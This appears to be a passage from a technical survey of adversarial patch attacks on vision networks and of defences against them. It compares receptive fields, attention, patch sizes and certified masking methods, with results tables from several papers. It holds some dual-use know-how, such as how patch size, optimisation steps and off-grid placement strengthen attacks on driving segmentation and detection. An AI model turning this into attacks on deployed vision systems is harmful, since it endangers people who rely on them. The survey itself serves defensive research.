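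*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) provides a newer size curve for Swin-B, measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its attack is designed to keep the patch invisible. It makes a separate patch for each image, searches for a suitable position and targets the class "toaster".

| Share of image | Success on Swin-B |
|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% |
| 4% | 90.7% |
| 6% | 94.2% |
| 8% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 98.1% |
| 14% | 99.4% |

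This attack succeeds more often with a patch covering 4% of the image than Shao's universal patch does at 4.6%, even though its patch is also meant to go unnoticed by people. The patch size needed to fool the same network therefore depends strongly on whether the attacker can adapt the patch to the image.

The curve also depends on computing time, which was capped at 1,000 steps per patch. With the patch fixed at 6% of the image, Dutta and Zhang reached 86.0% success with 500 steps, 94.2% with 1,000 and 98.6% with 3,500. The extra steps raised success about as much as doubling the patch's area would have. The patch size at which success levels off therefore depends partly on how many steps the search is allowed.

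Dutta and Zhang also attacked convolutional networks, but with patches of 84×84 pixels (14% of the image). The attacks succeeded 99.1% of the time on VGG16, 99.5% on ResNet-50, 99.6% on the small Swin-T and 99.4% on Swin-B. These rates are all too close to 100% to rank the architectures, which would require smaller patches.

The patches could also succeed without covering the point that Grad-CAM marked as most important. That point lay outside the patch in 81.3% of cases on Swin-B, compared with 53.7% on ResNet-50. A map of important regions is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether a patch is affecting the network. Grad-CAM doesn't measure attention weights, so a patch may still have redirected attention within some heads.

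### Large patches on newer transformers

In September 2025, Cools and colleagues used very large patches to make four transformers miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of people. These results bear less on the architecture than they seem to. Cools and colleagues describe them as evidence that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they carried over a method first used against convolutional object detectors, and they appear to have optimised a separate patch for each transformer, since they list a different number of training steps for each one. Their one example of a patch moving between models involved two transformers, with a pattern made for one ViT lowering another ViT's probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

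The task had only two classes, so any loss of evidence for "person" favoured the attacker's answer. On ImageNet, the same loss could favour any of the 999 other classes.

DINOv3's 65.17% failure rate under attack is especially hard to interpret. In one of the paper's two evaluations, the model found only 68.58% of people in ordinary test images after adaptation to the task. It would then have missed about 31% without any patch, so ordinary errors could account for nearly half of the failure rate. That evaluation gives DINOv3 an accuracy of 81.0% without a patch, while the other gives 94.2%, and Cools and colleagues don't reconcile the two. They leave a comparison with random noise patches to future work, so it remains unclear how much of the damage on any of the four models comes from the adversarial pattern.

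## Predictions far from the patch

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a wrong answer doesn't show how far the patch's influence travelled. Segmentation networks label every pixel, and object detectors make a separate prediction for each object. Neither averages over all positions at the end, so an experimenter can see which predictions changed and measure their distance from the patch.

The theoretical receptive field strictly limits how far from a patch predictions can change. If the field is r pixels wide, a patch cannot change the label of a pixel more than (r − 1)/2 pixels away from it, horizontally or vertically. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that range an attacker can use.

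### Attacking objects from a distance

In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) attacked street scenes of 512×1024 pixels by changing only background pixels, such as road and buildings. They tried to make the network label vehicles and people as the nearest background class. They then repeated the attack using only background pixels at least a given distance from every vehicle and person.

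The table gives the share of object pixels that received the attacker's label. The attack stopped once this share reached 90%, so higher values were not possible.

| Network | How it gathers context | Any distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolution | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
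| DANet | Attention over positions and channels | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pooling over regions of several sizes | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned weights between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | Shrinking and re-enlarging the feature map | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

FCN and PSANet are the best pair to compare because both use ResNet-50 and their developers trained them together. At 100 pixels, the attack on PSANet still relabels 65% of the object pixels, while the attack on FCN relabels almost none.

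The theoretical field of a standard ResNet-50 extends about 240 pixels to each side. If FCN's field is similar, changing the background 100 pixels away could in theory change a label, but the attack didn't achieve this. That result is expected if the effective field limits an attacker's reach, although a stronger attack might succeed. Kim and colleagues measured a σ of 64 pixels for a ResNet-50 classifier. A field that wide would leave considerable influence beyond 50 pixels, so this FCN's effective field is probably narrower.

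As distance increases across the table, the excluded zone grows and the attacker has fewer pixels to change. When the distance rose from 50 to 150 pixels, the Euclidean length of the total change to the image fell by about half for both FCN and PSANet.

#### One patch for every scene

In the distance experiment, the attacker could change large parts of the background. In a second experiment, Nakka and Salzmann used a single rectangular patch at the centre of the image. They optimised one pattern on 100 scenes, tested it on 400 others and counted the pixels whose labels changed, including those under the patch. Each pixel value could change by at most 30% of its range, so the attacker had less freedom than in an ordinary patch attack.

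| Patch size | Share of image area | FCN | DRN | DANet | PSPNet | PSANet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51×102 | 1.0% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 37% | 26% |
| 76×157 | 2.3% | 4% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 60% | 58% |
| 102×204 | 4.0% | 9% | 14% | 15% | 27% | 70% | 76% |
| 153×306 | 9.0% | 18% | 28% | 42% | 83% | 90% | 90% |

In FCN, the area with changed labels is about twice the patch's area at every patch size. If the changed pixels formed an even border around the largest patch, it would be about 44 pixels wide. In PSANet, the smallest patch changes labels over 37 times its own area.

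In the table, networks with attention are not consistently more or less vulnerable than networks without it. DANet's attention connects all positions, but a patch covering 4% of the image changes only 15% of its labels, compared with 27% for PSPNet, which uses pooling. U-Net, which has no attention, is about as vulnerable as PSANet, which does. A patch can affect distant predictions only if the network connects those positions to the patch, but the size of the effect depends on the network's design and training.

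Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable because they use more context, but their accuracy figures fit this only partly. The usual measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the true labels for a class overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all classes. Without an attack, DANet scores 67% and FCN 66%, yet DANet is much easier to attack from a distance. U-Net, which Nakka and Salzmann trained themselves, scores only 33.7% and is among the most vulnerable.

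An attacker who chooses where to perturb each image needs less area than one who perturbs the whole background. Nakka and Salzmann divided the background into blocks of 60×120 pixels and searched for those with the most influence on the objects' predicted labels. By perturbing only 5% of the background pixels, they changed the labels of 44% of the object pixels in PSANet and about 1% in FCN. The blocks could lie right next to the objects, so this result is stronger evidence about the effect of placement than about the effect of distance.

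### Separating attention from the backbone

In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared the effective receptive fields of segmentation networks with their resistance to a patch. They measured the fields with gradients averaged over 1,000 images from ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The field was fairly small for ConvNeXt, which has no attention, and medium-sized for Swin, whose attention works within windows. It covered almost the whole image for ViT, which has global attention.

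Yuan and colleagues then optimised a 150×150 patch in the lower right corner of each image for 400 steps. They don't give the image size, but at 512×512, a common size for ADE20K, the patch covers 8.6% of the area. The attacker wanted to impose a complete false label map. In the first version of the task, every class in the image had to become a particular class that wasn't there. In the second, the labels had to form stripes of absent classes. The score is the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's map, so a low score means the attack had little success.

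| Backbone | Segmentation method | Attention | Replaced classes | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | UPerNet | None | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-101 | FCN | None | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| PoolFormer | FPN | None | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Swin | UPerNet | Windowed | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Swin | SeMask | Windowed | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Non-local layer | Global | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| ViT | Segmenter | Global | 74.6% | 64.2% |
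| DeiT | UPerNet | Global | 79.2% | 85.1% |

An attacker who controlled every label under the patch and none outside it would score about 8.6%, the patch's assumed share of the image. The three networks without attention have the lowest scores, between 4.7% and 9.6%, so the patch may have imposed the attacker's labels on little more than the area it covered.

Two rows of the table help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer. PoolFormer keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with spatial pooling, and it scores close to the convolutional networks. The non-local network adds global attention to the features extracted by a convolutional backbone. It scores 40.4%, compared with 7.0% for FCN on the deeper ResNet-101. A strong remote effect evidently does not require tokens or the rest of the transformer design.

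The three UPerNet rows use the same segmentation method with different backbones. The score rises from 5.9% for ConvNeXt to 20.8% for Swin and 79.2% for DeiT.

#### What else could explain the scores

The networks in these comparisons still differ in more than their effective field. The backbones differ in depth, training and feature-map resolution, and the non-local network differs from FCN in its backbone as well as its attention. Gaps of a few points mean little, because ViT scores 74.6% in one of the paper's comparisons and 70.4% in another. Yuan and colleagues provide stronger evidence by capping the attention weights in some networks, which lowered the attacker's scores.

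A complete false label map is also hard to achieve, because the patch has to produce a particular class in each region. A network could lose most of its correct labels without coming close to the attacker's map, so Yuan and colleagues also measured how many pixels outside the patch kept their correct label when the attacker tried to replace the classes. SegFormer is another transformer that they count as having global attention.

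| Network | Attention | Correct without a patch | Correct outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, non-local layer | Global | 80.2% | 9.1% |
| SegFormer | Global | 82.1% | 7.6% |
| Swin, SeMask | Windowed | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Swin, UPerNet | Windowed | 82.3% | 41.6% |

By this measure, the non-local network is almost as vulnerable as SegFormer, and both Swin networks lose about half or more of their correct labels. Windowed attention slows the spread of a patch's influence but doesn't confine it to one place, because Swin shifts its windows between layers. Yuan and colleagues don't report this measure for the three networks without attention, so it isn't clear how many distant labels the patch changed to a class other than the intended one in those networks.

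#### Distance matters less than size

With global attention, the patch's position makes little difference, even though a patch in a corner is much further from most of the image than one at the centre. For SegFormer, the score for replaced classes was between 46.6% and 49.3% with the patch in each of the four corners, and 52.4% with it at the centre.

Size matters considerably more:

| Patch size | Share of a 512×512 image | Replaced classes | Stripes |
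|---|---|---|---|
| 100×100 | 3.8% | 31.7% | 18.2% |
| 125×125 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 29.9% |
| 150×150 | 8.6% | 49.3% | 40.0% |
| 175×175 | 11.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |

Global attention thus removes most of the disadvantage of distance, but patch size still matters because a larger patch controls more tokens and gives the attacker more ways to influence the rest of the image.

Remote effects also appear in recent work on segmentation for driving. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a street scene in which a patch makes the network PIDNet-L mislabel pixels outside it. *OmniPatch* (2026) aims for one patch that works on both transformers and convolutional networks. Such a patch can't rely on attention alone, because it also has to work on networks without attention.

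### Hiding objects from a detector

Object detectors give a more direct test of what happens when the receptive field shrinks. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a convolutional detector whose output units have receptive fields covering the whole image. They placed a 100×100 patch (5.8% of the image area) near the top left corner of 416×416 images and used only images in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch. They also ignored false detections at the patch, so the results reflect missed or misclassified objects elsewhere.

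A patch made for each image lowered mean average precision from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white square and a square of random noise in the same place did no harm, so the adversarial pattern caused the drop.

Saha and colleagues then tried to reduce the detector's use of distant pixels in several ways. They tested each version with universal patches, which had one pattern per object class:

| Detector | No patch | With patch |
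|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| 1×1 kernels in the final layers | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Training with objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Training with a penalty on distant gradients | 76.1% | 64.8% |

With 1×1 kernels in the final layers, the receptive field was much smaller and the patch had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the attack depended on the width of the field, but the change also reduced the detector's capacity and lowered its precision on images without a patch by 17 points.

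The gradient penalty does not change the theoretical field. During training, it penalises detections whose scores depend on features outside the object's box. Precision without a patch hardly fell, and the loss caused by the patch dropped from 20.6 to 11.3 points. The remaining loss shows that a narrow effective field does not guarantee protection. This detector still did better under attack than the one with the smaller theoretical field, because it was much more accurate without a patch.

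### When a wider field protects

In optical flow, a wider receptive field can have the opposite effect. Optical flow networks estimate how far each pixel has moved between two successive video frames. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) found in *Attacking Optical Flow* that patches severely disrupted some of these networks. They attributed the weakness to the encoder-decoder design, which shrinks the feature map and then enlarges it again.

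Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, traced the problem to how some networks match local features between frames. FlowNetC, the most vulnerable network, computes these features for both frames and compares them in a correlation layer. FlowNetS has a similar encoder-decoder design without this layer, and patches affected it far less.

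An optimised 102×102 patch (2.1% of a 384×1280 image) at the worst position raised FlowNetC's average error from 11.5 to 52.7 pixels. The patch must have affected distant predictions, because if the whole increase came from the area under the patch, the average error there would have to grow by almost 2,000 pixels, more than the width of the image.

The patches contained repeating patterns. Each feature that FlowNetC compares has a theoretical receptive field of only 31×31 pixels, so many of these fields fit inside a 102×102 patch and contain nearly the same pattern. The correlation layer then finds many equally good matches, and later layers spread the resulting errors to the surrounding area. A wider field also includes pixels outside the patch, which help to identify the correct match.

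Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation with a circular patch of black and white stripes, which needed no optimisation. They also built a version of FlowNetC with more layers before the comparison, which widened the receptive field to 103 pixels. The table gives the average error in pixels with the striped patch at its worst position.

| Network | Field before the comparison | No patch | 25×25 (0.1%) | 51×51 (0.5%) | 102×102 (2.1%) | 153×153 (4.8%) |
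|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 pixels | 11.5 | 16.7 | 29.1 | 46.1 | 52.3 |
| Modified FlowNetC | 103 pixels | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| RAFT | 106 pixels | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| PWC-Net | 631 pixels | 12.6 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 |

The patch sizes fit this explanation well. A 25×25 patch can't fill a 31×31 receptive field and does limited damage to FlowNetC, while a 51×51 patch can fill several and does much more damage. This result is the closest match to the idea that an attacker has to cover a unit's receptive field, but the relevant field is the one before the comparison, and widening it makes the network safer.

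The modified FlowNetC was also trained with a newer method, which could account for part of its improvement. Schrodi and colleagues therefore made RAFT more like FlowNetC, removing the separate part that supplies context and replacing the remaining early layers with FlowNetC's. With the 102×102 striped patch, the error was 19.1 pixels, compared with 10.1 when they removed only the context part. The early layers clearly affect vulnerability, although the modified RAFT remained far less vulnerable than FlowNetC.

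### From many labels to one class

How far a patch's effect spreads in a segmentation network is a poor guide to the patch size needed to fool a convolutional classifier. Nakka and Salzmann's central patch covered 2.3% of the image and changed only 4% of the labels in an FCN built on ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues changed almost every decision of a ResNet-50 classifier with patches covering 3% of the image. Some of this difference comes from the attacks, since Xiang and colleagues made a separate patch for each image and didn't limit how far its pixel values could change. The classifier's final averaging also matters, because it lets extreme scores near the patch affect the classifier's single answer, while in the FCN those scores change only nearby labels.

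For transformers, the reach of attention should carry over more directly to classification, because a patch can influence the class token in much the same way as it influences a distant image token. SegFormer's similar scores for all four corners also agree with the even vulnerability maps that Gu and colleagues found for DeiT classifiers.

The patch sizes themselves don't carry over from classification to segmentation. A single 16×16 square often fooled DeiT-small, whereas a patch covering several percent of the image imposed only part of a false label map on SegFormer. These segmentation attacks have to change many thousands of labels, each to a chosen class, rather than the single label that a classifier attack has to change.

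The ranking of architectures can also reverse when the attacker isn't confined to a patch. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which Swin's windowed attention made classifiers less robust to noise over the whole image than global attention did. They suggest that a classifier with global attention can compensate for a damaged region with evidence from elsewhere. In segmentation, however, global attention can spread a patch's damage to labels that would otherwise have been correct.

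## Putting limits back into networks with attention

Global attention lets a network use the whole image, but it also lets an adversarial patch influence every token. Researchers have tried to keep this benefit while forcing the attacker to use a large patch. Some change the attention step so that a small patch gets less weight. Others hide parts of the image or feature map from the network, which can make it possible to prove that patches up to a given size will fail.

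### Attention within windows

In Swin, tokens attend only to others in the same window, usually 7×7 tokens. In the first stage, each token represents 4×4 pixels, so a window is 28 pixels wide. Swin merges neighbouring tokens three times, and each merge doubles the width of a window in pixels, so in the last stage one window covers an entire 224×224 image. Swin also shifts the windows between layers, so information crosses their borders well before the last stage.

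The windows therefore delay the spread of a patch's influence but don't set a minimum patch size. Gu and colleagues suggest that Swin resists small patches about as well as convolutional networks do because a single patch interacts with different groups of tokens in different layers.

### Smoothing the attention weights

Smoothed Attention, the defence that Gu and colleagues propose, divides every attention score by a temperature τ greater than 1 before the softmax:

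a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m) / τ).

A patched token needs τ times as large a lead over the other tokens to gain the same weight as before. With 197 tokens and τ = 2, a lead of 9.9 gives it 42% of the weight instead of 99%. A lead of 19.8 restores the 99%, so smoothing makes attention harder to capture but doesn't limit how much the token can capture.

Gu and colleagues argue that smoothing keeps the attacked tokens closer to their values on the clean image. This need not hold in every head, because if a head normally gives 90% of its weight to one useful token, τ = 2 reduces that to 18% even when there is no patch. In their tests, smoothing made DeiT and LeViT (a network with convolutions followed by attention) harder to fool, with little loss of clean accuracy, but it hardly helped Swin. Their account of the method doesn't include an attack designed to produce larger leads,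 the obvious way to get around smoothing.

### Capping each attention weight

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* proposes the Robust Attention Mechanism, which sets an upper limit T on every attention weight. It first converts each attention score s to

s′ = ½ · (s / (1 + |s|) + 1) · ln((N − 1) · T / (1 − T)),

where N is the number of tokens. The fraction s / (1 + |s|) lies between −1 and 1, so s′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A token gets the most weight when its own s′ is at the top of this range and every other token's is at 0. Putting these values into the softmax gives a weight of exactly T.

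The limit applies to each token separately, so a larger patch can still take more weight. If a patch covers m tokens, they can together hold at most

m · c / (m · c + N − m), where c = (N − 1) · T / (1 − T).

For 196 tokens and a patch that lines up with the grid, this gives:

| Patch size | Share of image area | Tokens covered | Most weight at T = 0.1 | Most weight at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
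| 16×16 | 0.5% | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 4 | 31% | 64% |
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 9 | 51% | 80% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 16 | 66% | 88% |

Without a cap, one token can take almost all the weight in a head. With T = 0.1, an aligned patch has to be 48×48 pixels to take half the weight, so patch size matters again. But an attacker may do better by placing the patch off the grid. A 16×16 patch centred where four squares meet overlaps four tokens, which raises the maximum weight it can take from 10% to 31%, though it controls only a quarter of the pixels behind each token.

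Yuan and colleagues tested values of T from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.3 because the defence weakened again below that. They explain that a very low limit leaves too little difference between the tokens. The conversion restricts attention even more than the cap alone would. It maps a score of 0 to the middle of the range, so if all the other tokens have scores of 0, a single token can receive at most 4.5% of the weight at T = 0.3. Its share gets close to 30% only if the other tokens have strongly negative scores.

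### Normalised queries and keys

Some transformers scale every query and key to a fixed length, mainly to keep training stable. The attention score then depends only on the angle between the two vectors and a scale factor g. It lies between −g and g, so no token can lead another by more than 2g. One of 196 tokens can therefore take at most

exp(2g) / (exp(2g) + 195)

of the weight. This gives the same 10% limit as T = 0.1 if g is 1.54. But if the vectors have 64 entries with a typical size of 1, the usual division by √64 leaves g at 8, and one token can take more than 99.99%. Networks often learn the scale during training, and nothing in ordinary training keeps it small. Normalisation therefore limits a patch only if the designer also holds the scale down, which flattens useful attention just as a low cap does.

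### From one layer to the whole network

All these limits apply to one head in one layer. After the first layer, other tokens carry information from the patch, and the next layer mixes them again. Suppose that in every layer each token takes 10% of its new value from the patched token and the rest from the others, while the patched token stays under the attacker's control. After 12 layers, 0.9¹², or about 28%, of a token's value is free of the patch. Skip connections slow this down. If half of each new value comes from the token's own previous value and the other half from attention, about 54% is still free of the patch after 12 layers.

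Real layers transform the tokens as well as averaging them, so the influence could grow faster or slower than this. A proof for the whole network would have to follow the worst case through every layer, including the small networks that process each token between the attention steps. The cap on the attention weights is only one part of such a proof.

### Measured gains from limiting attention

Yuan and colleagues compared their mechanism to a softmax temperature on segmentation networks, using a 150×150 patch (8.6% of a 512×512 image). They again used the attack that replaces every class in the image. The last three columns give the attacker's score, so lower figures mean a better defence. The figures for the undefended networks differ slightly from those in the paper's first comparison.

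| Network | Clean mIoU, undefended | Clean mIoU, capped | Attack, undefended | Attack, temperature | Attack, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, non-local layer | 42.1% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
| ViT, Segmenter | 49.7% | 49.1% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DeiT, UPerNet | 45.4% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| Swin, SeMask | 49.4% | 48.6% | 30.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| Swin, UPerNet | 47.6% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

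The capped networks lose less than one point of clean accuracy. The temperature lowers clean accuracy more on some networks, taking ViT from 49.7% to 44.8%. Both defences also help Swin, so limits on weight can add to the effect of windows.

The mechanism also drops half of the attention weights at random, even when the trained network is in use. Nearly all the gain comes from the cap. On SegFormer, the cap alone lowered the attacker's score from 49.3% to 34.1%, random dropping alone to 46.8%, and the two together to 33.7%.

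The defence makes the attacker use roughly twice the patch area for the same result. A 150×150 patch scores 33.7% on the defended SegFormer, and interpolating between the measured sizes gives the same score on the undefended version at about 105×105 pixels. Similarly, a 175×175 patch on the defended network matches one of about 130×130 on the undefended network. The defence's advantage shrinks as the patch grows, from 18 points at 100×100 to 13 points at 175×175, as one would expect from a separate limit on each token.

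The attacker's score makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack still ruins most of the output although it fails to impose much of the intended map. Under attack, the undefended SegFormer correctly labels 7.6% of pixels outside the patch. The defended one correctly labels 13.9%, compared with 82.2% when there is no patch.

Yuan and colleagues also designed two attacks aimed at the attention weights. These scored 30.8% and 31.2% on the defended SegFormer, compared with 33.7% for the standard attack, and the gap was much wider on DeiT. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it and use the standard attack, so a lower score means the new attacks were poorly optimised or had the wrong objective. The strongest attack they tried was AutoAttack, an existing collection of attacks, which scored 39.1% on SegFormer and 60.4% on DeiT. The measured gains are therefore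 plausible, but a better adaptive attack might reduce them.

### Voting with fewer tokens

A defender can prove robustness to patches by controlling which pixels can affect a prediction. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* introduces Smoothed ViT, which applies Levine and Feizi's voting over image strips to a vision transformer.

A transformer can drop the tokens that contain none of the strip and run on the rest, whereas a convolutional network has to process the blank area around each strip. A strip 19 pixels wide overlaps two or three of the 14 columns of squares in a 224×224 image, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. The tests by Naseer and colleagues showed that transformers also work well when squares are missing.

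Xiang and colleagues report that Smoothed ViT has a certified accuracy of 38.2% against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, compared with 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's original version, which uses a ResNet. Both use the same proof, so the gain comes from better predictions on the strips. But each vote still uses only a narrow strip of the image, and attention is global only within that strip. Two related methods, ECViT and ViP, raise certified accuracy to 41.7% and 40.4%.

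### Detecting a patch by masking attention

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) warns of possible patches but doesn't recover the right class. It first classifies the whole image with a transformer, then repeats the classification with only a small block of tokens excluded from attention, moving the block one square at a time until it has been everywhere on the grid. If every prediction matches the original one, the method accepts the answer. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

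A 32×32 patch can touch up to three squares along each axis, so the block has to cover 3×3 squares. The block has 12 possible positions along each axis, or 144 in all. Each masked prediction still uses at least 187 of the 196 image tokens, and each of these tokens can attend to all the others.

Suppose the network gives the right class for a clean image at all 144 block positions, and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one block position hides the patch completely, so the prediction there is the same as on the clean image and still right. A wrong answer on the full image would disagree with this prediction and cause an alarm. The attacker can therefore trigger an alarm but cannot get a wrong answer accepted. This guarantee does not cover images that the network gets wrong at one or more block positions without a patch.

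Huang and colleagues also hid the same regions in the input of a ResNet-50. Without extra training for the defence, the two networks had similar clean accuracy, 81.8% for ViT-B and 80.6% for ResNet-50. The last column shows the share of patch-free images on which the ViT version raised an alarm.

| Patch size | Share of image area | Certified, ViT-B | Certified, ResNet-50 | False alarms, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
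| 16×16 | 0.5% | 72.0% | 62.7% | 19.7% |
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 26.5% |
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 39.6% |
| 96×96 | 18.4% | 44.1% | 30.1% | 53.3% |
| 112×112 | 25.0% | 37.1% | 24.1% | 60.9% |

The transformer has the higher certified accuracy at every size, although undefended transformers tend to be easier to fool with small patches. Once a mask removes the patch, global attention can no longer spread the patch's effect, and the transformer benefits from its tolerance of missing squares.

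The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. At a patch size of 2%, more than a quarter of ordinary ImageNet images trigger a false alarm. Training with hidden regions raises certified accuracy at this size to 69.4% and lowers the false alarm rate to 24.1%. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can also trigger alarms deliberately.

Another experiment shows why it helps to keep most of the image visible. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32×32 to 20×20 pixels and filled the rest of the frame with padding. They retrained the convolutional networks used for comparison and kept the patch at 2.4% of the frame. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, while PatchGuard's fell from 53.2% to 10.8% and that of voting over strips fell from 51.9% to 1.0%. When the object is small, few local features or strips contain much of it, so the right class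 can't build a large enough lead. PatchCensor certifies detection, which is an easier task, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other two, but the drops are much larger for the two methods that rely on local evidence.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser also hides parts of the image, but it recovers the right class instead of raising an alarm. It works with any classifier because it masks the input and leaves the network's layers unchanged. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of the expected size, wherever the patch appears.

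For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, six mask positions in each direction (36 masks in total) are enough if each mask is 64×64 pixels (8.2% of the image) and neighbouring positions are no more than 33 pixels apart. Three positions in each direction would give only nine masks, but each would have to be 96×96 pixels (18%) and would hide more of the object.

A simple majority vote over the masked images would not be safe. Only the masks that cover the patch remove its influence, and they may be a small minority. Always trusting the minority would fail too, since a mask on a clean image can change the prediction just by hiding the object. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to tell these cases apart:

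1. It classifies the image with each mask in turn. If all predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they don't agree, it examines every mask whose prediction differs from the majority. It keeps that mask in place and adds each mask in the set as a second one. If all these predictions match the one made with the first mask alone, it returns their class.
3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, it returns the majority class.

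The defender can certify an image if the network gives the right class under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs that use the same mask twice, so the check requires 666 predictions.

This check is sufficient because if an attacker adds a patch of the expected size to an image that passes, at least one mask will cover the patch completely. With that mask in place, the network predicts the right class, whichever second mask is added.

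If all first-round predictions agree, they must agree on the right class, because the prediction with M is among them. If they disagree, PatchCleanser may examine a dissenting mask that gives a wrong class. When it adds M as a second mask, the prediction changes to the right class. PatchCleanser then rejects the wrong class because the second-round predictions don't all match it.

PatchCleanser can therefore return a wrong class only in the last step, where it returns the majority class. But if the majority is wrong, M is a dissenting mask. All the predictions made with M and a second mask are right, so PatchCleanser returns the right class before the last step. The result is right whatever the patch contains.

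The proof does not depend on the network's receptive field. It holds even when a pixel can influence every token in the first layer, as in a ViT, because M removes the patch before that layer. The defender needs a good estimate of the patch's size and shape to choose the masks, and defending against several patches at once requires a different set of masks.

PatchCleanser lowers the clean accuracy of a ViT-B by only 1.2 points, from 83.7%. But in tests by Xiang and colleagues, it processes 2.1 images per second, compared with 191.7 for the undefended network.

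### Masking inside the network

PATCHCURE reduces this computation by applying the masks to a feature map instead of the image. The layers before the masks run once per image, and only the layers after them run again for every mask. The early layers must have small receptive fields, because otherwise a patch could affect the entire feature map before a mask could remove its effect.

Xiang and colleagues build such layers from a transformer by dividing the tokens into groups and allowing attention only within each group. The groups stay the same from layer to layer, unlike Swin's shifted windows, so a patch cannot affect tokens outside the groups it touches. One version uses groups of 14×2 squares, which form strips 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image. A 32×32 patch can touch two of these strips.

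The designer can choose how many of the 12 layers come before the masks. The remaining layers use ordinary global attention. Against 2% patches, the version with strips gives these results:

| Layers with local attention | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
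| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

Replacing local attention with global attention raises both clean and certified accuracy, as long as the masks come first. With groups of 2×2 squares, whose receptive field is only 32×32 pixels, replacing it in all 12 layers raises clean accuracy from 71.3% to 82.5% and certified accuracy from 46.8% to 61.6%, but reduces speed from 158.1 to 2.0 images per second. The version with strips gains much less, most likely because its masks have to hide whole strips.

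Larger groups also widen the receptive field before the masks, which spreads a patch's influence to more tokens. Xiang and colleagues found that this made the version with strips and only local layers the most sensitive to larger patches.

### Recovery and detection compared

The following table compares these methods on ImageNet with one square patch covering 2% of the image. Recovery methods must return the right class despite the patch, while detection methods may raise an alarm instead. For detection methods, an alarm on a clean image counts as an error. Huang and colleagues ignore these alarms when they report PatchCensor's clean accuracy as 82.7%, so the table uses the share of clean images that PatchCensor both accepts and classifies correctly.

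| Guarantee | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Recovery | ViP | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| Recovery | ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| Recovery | PATCHCURE, strips, 12 local layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Recovery | PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Recovery | PATCHCURE, 2×2 groups, no local layers | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
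| Detection | PATCHCURE, strips, 12 local layers | 64.7% | 64.7% | 196.8 |
| Detection | PatchCensor, with extra training | 69.4% | 69.4% | not given |
| Detection | ViT with the Minority Reports method | 74.3% | 74.3% | 2.5 |
| Detection | ViP | 74.6% | 74.6% | 2.5 |

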